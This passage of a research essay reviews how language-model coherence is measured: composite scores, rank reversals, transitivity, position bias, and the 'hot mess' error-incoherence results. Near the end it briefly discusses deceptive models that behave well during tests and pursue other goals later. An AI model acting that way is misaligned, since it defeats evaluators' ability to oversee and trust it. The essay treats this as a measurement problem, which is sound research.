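Between the two composites, GPT-4o falls from second to eleventh, and Llama 3.1 8B rises from tenth to first. The rank correlation is −0.28, so a model that does well on one composite tends, if anything, to do slightly worse on the other. The reversal is far from complete, since Ministral 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are near the top of both.

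Averaging all six indices with equal weights nearly reproduces the second ranking. The average has a rank correlation of 0.98 with that ranking and −0.17 with the first. With equal weights, the indices that vary most across the models determine the order. Label invariance and IIA each vary by about 0.8, while completeness varies by 0.24 and transitivity by 0.14.

The same thing would happen with film recommendations. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models on MovieLens data. Transitivity failed in 5 to 13 percent of cases and IIA in 30 to 59 percent. The economist Amartya Sen's condition α requires that an item chosen from a large menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. This condition failed in 37 to 65 percent of cases. Under his condition β, two items that are both acceptable on a small menu should be either both acceptable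 or both unacceptable on a larger one. Condition β failed in only 4 to 6 percent of cases.

In an equal average of the four failure rates, differences in transitivity could separate two of these models by at most 2 percentage points, and differences in β by at most half a point. Differences in IIA and α could each separate them by about 7 points. IIA and α both concern what happens to a choice when other options are added or removed, so an average that includes both partly counts the same failure twice.

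### Why weak preferences raise some scores

Llama 3.1 8B's first place is fairly robust to the choice of weights. The model ranks first whenever each of the four varying indices gets at least 12 percent of their combined weight. But its high scores partly reflect how weak its preferences are.

Both label invariance and IIA use the formula

index = 2 / (1 + exp(gap / temperature)).

For label invariance, the gap is the difference between the logits of two letters that stand for the same portfolio. For IIA, it is the amount by which the third portfolio changes the logit difference between the original two. A high temperature shrinks either gap and raises the index. It also spreads probability to words that are not on the menu, which lowers completeness. Transitivity doesn't change because it depends only on which option is more probable.

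Suppose a model's choices between different portfolios are transitive. When "A" and "B" stand for the same portfolio, the model gives a logit of 20 to "A", 18 to "B" and 0 to each of 100,000 other words.

| Temperature | Label invariance | Completeness | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.002 | 1 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 leaves this model's logits unchanged, but makes the model look about three times as coherent by label invariance and half as coherent by the average of completeness and transitivity.

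Weak preferences have the same effect as a high temperature on any index that depends on the size of a gap, if the model's biases are equally weak. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's scale, the change in logits when a portfolio becomes one unit more valuable to the model. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest scale (0.039) and the highest scores for label invariance and IIA. Gemma 4 has the largest scale (1.482), the lowest IIA score and the joint-lowest label invariance score. Across all twelve models, scale has a rank correlation of −0.80 with label invariance and −0.58 with IIA. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the main exception, with the second-largest scale but the third-best IIA score.

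The order can reverse when models are ranked by the effect on their actual choices. Buchanan and Foster also counted how often a model chose the same menu position before and after two portfolios swapped places. When one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, this happened in 14.4 percent of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best label invariance score, but only 4.4 percent for Gemma 4, which had one of the worst. On menus with two different portfolios, Llama's average bias was 0.17 logits and Gemma's was 0.57. But Llama's preferences are so weak that its smaller bias was equivalent to roughly 4.5 percentage points of expected return, against 0.4 for Gemma.

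Buchanan and Foster changed the scale directly by fine-tuning three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale rose, IIA fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496, while transitivity stayed at 1.000. Label invariance stayed above 0.99, presumably because the training penalised label bias and left hardly any gap to magnify. By the formula, quadrupling the scale should have lowered IIA only to about 0.80, so the stronger preferences must also have changed how the model reacted to the third portfolio.

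Training can also raise one composite while lowering another. Buchanan and Foster trained a more risk-averse version of Llama in two ways, one that only matched the target preferences and one that also penalised several kinds of incoherence. The penalties raised IIA from 0.587 to 0.800, but transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, with five of 120 chains forming cycles. The average of label invariance and IIA rose from 0.79 to 0.89, while the average of completeness and transitivity fell from almost 1 to 0.97.

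### Other choices that change the order

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, allows less of this. The minimum allows none, because only the worst score counts. For three of the models in the portfolio experiment, each method picks a different winner:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
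|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.798 | At most 0.27 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0.718 | 0.373 | 0.009 |

GPT-4o's win on the minimum comes from a difference of 0.001 in label invariance, which is too small to mean anything.

Rescaling the scores before averaging changes the order too. Suppose a researcher rescales each of the four varying indices so that the lowest model scores 0 and the highest scores 1, which stops the indices with the widest spread from dominating. Llama 3.1 70B, almost tied for fourth place on the plain average, drops to tenth because its low completeness now counts for more. Llama 3.1 8B still comes first, with 0.888 against 0.774 for Gemma 2. But if the researcher removes Llama 3.1 70B from the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B becomes the lowest scorer on completeness, its composite falls to 0.740, and Gemma 2 overtakes it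 with 0.768. The composite therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the order of the top two models depends on whether the tenth-placed model is included.

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) has a milder version of this problem. Its benchmark contains multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of economic rationality, from arithmetic to game theory. It scores models by the share of correct answers and by a normalised score that adjusts for how often a random guess would be right. Falcon 7B Instruct ranked seventh on the first measure and tenth on the second, while Llama 13B ranked tenth and then seventh. The six models that did better than guessing kept the same order, and only models that did worse changed places.

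#### Pass-or-fail tests

A model's rank can also depend on whether a test is pass-or-fail or graded. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in increasing order of desirability. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and scored the results in three ways. A model passes the strict test if it chooses the ladder statement at least as often with each step up. The second score measures how closely the seven frequencies fit a curve that moves in one direction, and the third is a test for a statistically significant trend in those frequencies.

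| Configuration | Passes strict test | Fit to a one-directional curve | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% (1st of 16) | 0.955 | 58.0% (16th) |
| Nemotron 3 Super, without reasoning | 71.9% (6th) | 0.965 | 89.6% (1st) |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% (16th) | 0.964 | 87.4% (2nd) |

Across the 16 configurations, the rank correlation between the strict test and the trend test is −0.58. A likely reason is that a flat line passes the strict test. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes because its frequency of choosing them never falls, but it shows no trend. Claude's average curves were notably flat. A model that chooses the option more often as it improves, except for one small dip, fails the strict test but may show a very clear trend.

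Neither result shows which model is more coherent. Always rejecting the ladder statement is consistent if the alternative is much better, so the lack of a trend is not in itself a defect. Ajavi and colleagues use the strict test as their main measure of coherence and the others to check that models respond to the ladders at all. That is a reasonable use of the trend test, but averaging the three scores into a composite would make the trend test another measure of coherence.

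#### How many questions each criterion gets

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reports a single rationality score, the share of decisions that satisfy four axioms of expected utility theory. In such a score, an axiom with more questions counts for more. This weighting could reverse a ranking in the portfolio experiment, which used 7,786 prompts for completeness, 930 for IIA and 170 for label invariance. Weighting the six indices by their numbers of prompts would put GPT-4o slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.926 to 0.923. With equal weights, Llama scores 0.942 and GPT-4o 0.718.

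A single score can also hide differences in what the criteria mean. Tak and colleagues test completeness by asking each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and count a changed answer or an answer of "incomparable" as a failure. An agent that always picks the first option therefore fails their completeness test, but would get a perfect completeness score from Buchanan and Foster. An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms but would be useless as an adviser.

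### Whether the criteria share a common factor

A defender of composite scores could argue that the criteria all imperfectly measure one underlying trait, as marks in different school subjects may partly reflect general ability. The choice of weights matters less if models that do well on one criterion usually do well on the others.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, provide data to test this for ten older models. Each model compared pairs of items in three tasks: judging summaries, ranking documents by relevance and putting events in order. The researchers measured how often the choices among five items contained no cycle, how often an answer survived a change in the order of the items, and how often the model correctly reversed its answer when the question was negated. They ran the tests with direct answers and again with models reasoning before they answered. The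 rank correlations across the ten models are as follows:

| Task | Transitivity and order | Transitivity and negation | Order and negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, direct | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Documents, direct | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Events, direct | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, reasoning | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Documents, reasoning | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Events, reasoning | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

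With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and most of the direct results are below that. Individual models also score very unevenly across criteria. On summaries, Mistral 7B scored 95.1 percent for transitivity but only 59.9 percent for order and 51.2 percent for negation.

Transitivity and order invariance are much more strongly linked when the models reason first. This may be because reasoning made many answers less consistent. Llama 2 7B's transitivity on summaries, for example, fell from 88.3 to 42.6 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can apply different standards to different comparisons when they reason, which would create cycles and also make answers change when the order does. They found that transitivity correlates strongly with how often a model repeats its answer when asked the same question again. The common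 factor may therefore be mostly repeatability, which a researcher could measure directly by asking each question several times.

Position bias may be another shared cause. Wang and colleagues found that models with a strong bias towards one position were also more likely to have cyclic preferences. If the bias causes the cycles, a composite would count it twice, once as a failure of invariance and again as a failure of transitivity.

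Halevy's experiment on delayed payments suggests that some forms of coherence are correlated in people too. Of the 66 students who satisfied stationarity, 62 percent also satisfied time consistency, compared with 29 percent of the other 51. Still, knowing whether a particular student satisfied stationarity would be a poor basis for guessing whether that student was time-consistent.

The portfolio experiment gives even weaker support for a common factor. Completeness and label invariance have a correlation of −0.33, largely because the two Llama models are relatively good at one and bad at the other. Correlations can also disappear when developers train for one criterion. For example, the penalties that improved Llama's IIA score reduced its transitivity. So a composite that summarizes models well when none were trained for these criteria could be misleading about models trained to score well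 on it.

### Weighting failures by their cost

A more promising defence is to weight each failure by its likely cost in money, which provides a common unit and bases the weights on something other than the researcher's taste. For incoherent probabilities, Andrews proposes using the bettor's guaranteed profit.

Even this measure depends on an arbitrary limit on the bettor's stakes. Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which will happen. Another gives 0.38 to each of three events, exactly one of which will happen.

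| Limit on the bettor | Profit from two events | Profit from three events |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes total at most 1 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Each stake is at most 1 | 0.100 | 0.140 |

The forecaster with two events is slightly more exploitable under a limit on total stakes, while the other is clearly more exploitable under a limit on each stake. The first limit suits a bettor with a fixed budget, and the second suits a market that caps individual bets. The critical cost efficiency index and the money pump index can also give conflicting results for the same purchases.

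The harm from a failure also depends on the choices an agent will face. In the portfolio experiment, position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, in 1,260 comparisons across the seven open models. It determined 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of those between portfolios with equal value under Buchanan and Foster's model of the preferences. So position bias mostly affects choices where the investor has little to lose. Weighting failures by their cost to the investor would give label invariance a small weight here, which favours the ranking with GPT-4o near the top.

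If an online shop lists its own products first and they are about as good as its rivals', a shopping assistant that favors products listed first barely harms the customer but harms the rivals a great deal. A regulator and a customer could therefore agree on every measurement and still weight label invariance differently.

Losses don't simply add up, either. The professor loses nothing from her cyclic preferences if she never trades, and an exploiter needs different offers depending on whether she looks ahead. The weight on transitivity would have to depend on how she trades and how likely she is to meet an exploiter, which no fixed set of weights can express.

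Andrews stresses that a coherent agent can have terrible beliefs or goals. An adviser that consistently prefers to lose its client's money would pass every test of exploitability based on its own preferences. Weighting failures by the losses they cause works best when a developer knows what job a model will do, which failures cause losses and who bears them. The resulting score applies to that job, and another job may need different weights.

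### Reporting a profile

The alternative is to report each criterion separately. Raman and colleagues do this with "report cards", in which users choose the subjects, difficulty levels and scoring rules that matter to them. The cards can also show a model's score in its worst subject. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's ability to pick the option with the highest expected value varied considerably between subjects and was worst for choices between medical treatments.

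Separate scores can also expose faults in the tests that an overall average would hide. Models in that study did better at finding Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, than at repeatedly eliminating strategies that a rational player would never use. The benchmark treats elimination as one of the skills needed to find equilibria, so Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions did not test the skill properly.

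A profile still depends on how researchers measure each criterion. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact list of returns and risks, Ministral 3's label invariance rose from 0.088 to 0.725 and Gemma 2's fell from 0.797 to 0.487. This reversed the order of the two models. A useful profile would therefore give results for several wordings, state the temperature, and report the strength of a model's preferences next to any index that depends on that strength.

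Profiles also leave the hardest decision to the reader, who must still weigh the criteria if they can deploy only one model. The weight at which two models swap ranks is then more informative than a composite. For example, a developer choosing between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on completeness and IIA only needs to decide whether completeness deserves more than 87 percent of the total weight.

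## Why coherence appears both to rise and to fall with capability

As language models become more capable, their preferences form fewer cycles, but in some experiments a larger share of their errors varies from one attempt to the next. Researchers have described both trends as changes in "coherence", so coherence appears both to rise and to fall with capability.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

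Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open models and five proprietary ones to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and sampled random triples of outcomes to see how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. Cycles became much less frequent as scores rose, and occurred in less than 1 percent of triples for the largest models. More capable models were also more decisive, which on its own reduces the number of cycles in sampled choices.

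Those models only had to state a preference. Wang and colleagues made 20 models from ten providers carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and answered it. Each model saw 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions, most of them from Quora. In another experiment, the model picked one of two tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and started on it. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, but the models could not know this when they chose.

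The capability index in this study ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Quora-style questions, its correlation with the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Six other capability measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82, so the trend doesn't depend on the choice of index.

The measured rate of cycles depends partly on position bias. Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always took the first option would therefore be choosing at random between the two, and a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the occupational tasks, favouring the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

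When the researchers left out the models with strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles on the questions weakened to −0.60, with 14 models remaining. On the occupational tasks it was only −0.25, with 13 models. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would turn up 42 percent of the time (p = 0.42).

The correlation of −0.25 is weak evidence either way, because with so few models it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35. The exclusions also removed five of the eight lowest-scoring models, so the remaining models vary less in capability, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

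Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. That makes sense for estimating how often a model's choices will form cycles in use. But the filtered results are more relevant to whether capable models have more transitive preferences, because position bias is a failure of invariance.

Reasoning may also explain some of the trend. None of the six lowest-scoring models reasoned before answering, while all six of the highest-scoring ones could. Models that could reason had less than half the position bias of the others on the questions, and about a quarter of it on the occupational tasks.

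Ajavi and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning from that of model size within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The table gives the share of comparisons that passed their strict test. A model fails this test if it ever chooses a statement less often after the statement improves.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
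| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped models of every size, but the mid-sized model did best both with and without it. Nano with reasoning also beat the full-sized model without it. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

But their results don't contradict a cycle rate below 1 percent. A model that picks a statement over some alternative 95 percent of the time, and an improved version of the statement over the same alternative only 90 percent of the time, fails the strict test. It still prefers both versions to the alternative, so its majority choices need not contain a cycle.

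### The share of error that comes from variance

Hägele and colleagues studied what happens when models get things wrong. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its separate answers differ from their average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all the tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

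In coding tasks, the simplest case, a program scores 1 for each automatic test it passes and 0 for each it fails. If a model's programs pass a particular test with probability p, the expected error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on that test, which is the variance divided by the error, therefore equals the pass rate p.

Suppose a small model and a large one both attempt a task with 60 tests many times:

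| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it always passes | 28 | 45 |
| Other tests | Passes 32 tests 25% of the time | Passes 15 tests 80% of the time |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The large model has an eighth of the small model's error but more than three times its error-incoherence, because squared bias fell by a factor of 30 and variance by a factor of only 2.5. The large model is also more repeatable. On average, two of its attempts give the same result on 92 percent of the tests, compared with 80 percent for the small model.

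These figures don't measure whether a model's choices form cycles. When choosing which task to work on, the large model might follow a fixed ranking while the small one chooses in cycles, like the employer with her job applicants. Wang and colleagues would then find the larger model more coherent, Hägele and colleagues would find it more error-incoherent, and both would be right. If the two models swapped how they choose tasks, every number in the table would stay the same.

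Error-incoherence also cannot be calculated from the choices between tasks, because the calculation requires a measure of bias. Bias is the distance from a correct answer, and there is no correct answer to which task a model should prefer.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, answering MMLU questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the measure based on log probabilities, but squared errors gave similar results.

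The paper's most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Long reasoning often means that a question is hard, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the result trivial because models make more mistakes on hard questions.

But more mistakes don't automatically mean higher error-incoherence. If a model starts failing a coding test more often, its error-incoherence on that test falls because its pass rate does. For the overall figure to rise on harder tasks, a larger share of the errors must come from tests the model sometimes passes rather than tests it nearly always fails.

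Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty can't explain this, because the question was the same.

Allowing a model to reason for longer had the opposite effect. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Both results can hold because an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is stuck. Students who spend longest on an exam question are often the ones who don't know how to answer it, yet giving the whole class more time can still help. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes.

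Averaging several answers lowers error-incoherence much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For a model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, averaging four answers would reduce error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50, and averaging 32 would reduce it to 0.11. Averaging is seldom practical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

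Combining answers doesn't remove cycles in the same way. In the example with three meeting places, the adviser's majority choices still form a cycle.

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions.

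A larger model can improve in ways that push error-incoherence in either direction. Suppose there are ten easy coding tests and ten hard ones:

| Tests | Small model | Large model | Error-incoherence, small | Error-incoherence, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Passes nine 80% of the time, never the tenth | Always passes nine, never the tenth | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hard | Passes each 20% of the time | Passes each 50% of the time | 0.20 | 0.50 |

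The large model is better at programming on both the easy and the hard tests. On the easy tests, it no longer makes occasional slips, so its only remaining error is one it makes every time. On the hard tests, it now fails half the time, where before it usually failed.

Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split between easy and hard questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the models' error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. In Meta's Llama 3 family, error-incoherence didn't rise with size even on the hardest MMLU questions.

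The share of error due to variance rose most clearly with size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The share rose because larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance.

The researchers take this as evidence that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. The critic replies that the small networks missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their bias is very different from pursuing a wrong goal. This seems right, and it probably applies to the science questions too, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times most likely misunderstands the chemistry.

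Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent in a revised summary of their work, which is a fairer description of their results than a simple rise or fall.

### Why reasoning can improve compliance with the axioms

Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering comply more often with four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *Continuity* requires that if a sure $20 is better than $10 and worse than $30, some gamble between $10 and $30 is exactly as good as the $20. *Independence* requires that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

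This does not contradict the finding that longer reasoning goes with more error-incoherence, because the two studies made different comparisons. Tak and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning by models that were all reasoning. The studies mostly agree where their comparisons are most similar. When Hägele and colleagues changed the reasoning budget, more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models.

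The studies also collected answers differently. Tak and colleagues used greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, so there is no variance between samples to measure. Their scores depend on whether answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

One of their examples shows how much variation this can hide. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its reasoning, the model went back and forth over interest rates and leaned towards the $100 several times before answering "Indifferent". A test of the axioms records only that answer. If the researchers had sampled 30 times at a higher temperature, they might well have got a mixture of answers.

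Some of the improvement may also come from better arithmetic. In the tests of continuity and independence, the prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that calculates each lottery's average payout correctly will pass, whatever it would have chosen without that instruction. The tests of completeness and transitivity often didn't specify a goal, so they are better evidence about a model's own preferences.

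Reasoning does not always improve coherence. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, it made Llama 2 7B less transitive, perhaps because that model had no special training in reasoning.

### The dispute over the word

The idea behind error-incoherence goes back to a 2023 blog post by Sohl-Dickstein, who later became one of Hägele's co-authors. He questioned the common assumption about AI risk that a superintelligent system would pursue a single goal very consistently. He observed that people are intelligent yet constantly undermine their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

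He tested it with a small survey of scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within the groups of living creatures, organisations and models, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

The survey explained coherence to the raters with three questions:

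- How well can the entity's behaviour be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it not a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Whether an agent has a simple aim and whether it undermines itself can have different answers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the questions about utility and goals bring to mind something with a simple, specific aim, so a thermostat does better on them than Google. The question about self-undermining behaviour is about whether an agent's efforts work against each other, as when someone repeatedly makes and abandons the same resolution. A company with a thousand unrelated projects might do badly on simplicity even if none of them interfered with another.

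The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had understood the question differently from each other. He called the survey a pilot and suggested that its result could also arise because people find the plans of intelligent creatures harder to follow and mistake them for incoherence.

He also pointed out that an agent can become more effective while becoming less coherent. He treated effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.3, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30.

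Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' impressions with a calculated measure. The critic who objected to their terminology gave two examples. Under this measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake.

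One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model, but replied that the aim was to learn what failures look like when they happen, not how often they happen. A share is the right measure for that, because total error would mix the kind of failure with its frequency. This justifies the measure but not its name, since most readers will take "more incoherent" to mean that a model has become more erratic, and the large model in the coding example is less erratic than the small one.

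The critic also complained that the framework leaves out deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue other goals later. The researchers replied that consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal counts as bias. This is true only if the tests include situations in which the model pursues that goal. If a model behaves well throughout testing, its few errors could be mostly bias or mostly variance, and neither result would show what it does afterwards.

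Another commenter pointed to games in which the best strategy is to act at random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move a third of the time. If a researcher marked "rock" as the correct answer, two thirds of the player's moves would count as errors, and half of that error would be variance. The measure therefore suits tasks with a definite target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limit makes open-ended or hidden goals hard to study.

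The researcher who accepted "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name also listed other kinds of coherence that the work had not studied, including making few errors and making errors that are related within a single conversation. An agent that misreads its instructions and then follows the misreading faithfully for hours would be consistent within that conversation, even if it misread them differently in each conversation.

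### What a testable claim has to specify

A claim that coherence rises or falls with capability needs at least these details before anyone can test it:

- **The quantity.** This might be the share of triples that are cyclic, or the share of error that comes from variance. If it is a share, the total matters too.
- **The measure of capability.** Size, benchmark scores and reasoning are different things, and a comparison should vary one while holding the others as steady as possible.
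- **The tasks.** The claim should say whether all models face the same ones.
- **The way of collecting answers.** This includes the temperature, the number of repetitions, the order of the options and any averaging.

Error-incoherence can appear to rise with capability because the tasks change. Suppose a small model has an error-incoherence of 0.4 on easy tasks and 0.7 on hard ones, and a larger model has 0.3 and 0.7. The larger model is no worse on either, but if people use the small model for easy work and the larger one for hard work, the error-incoherence they observe will rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Hägele and colleagues expect something like this to happen as people give more capable models longer and harder tasks. Experiments on a fixed set of questions can't settle whether they are right.

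Researchers could test both trends on one family of models, with the same temperature and reasoning budget for every size. They could ask each model to choose between the two tasks in each of many pairs, 50 times in each order, and count cycles in the majority choices separately for each order. They could then have it attempt a fixed set of coding problems 30 times and report squared bias, variance and their ratio. Both trends would hold if larger models formed fewer cycles and variance made up a larger share of their error. If larger models did not form fewer cycles, the claim about transitivity would fail for that family, regardless of the error results.
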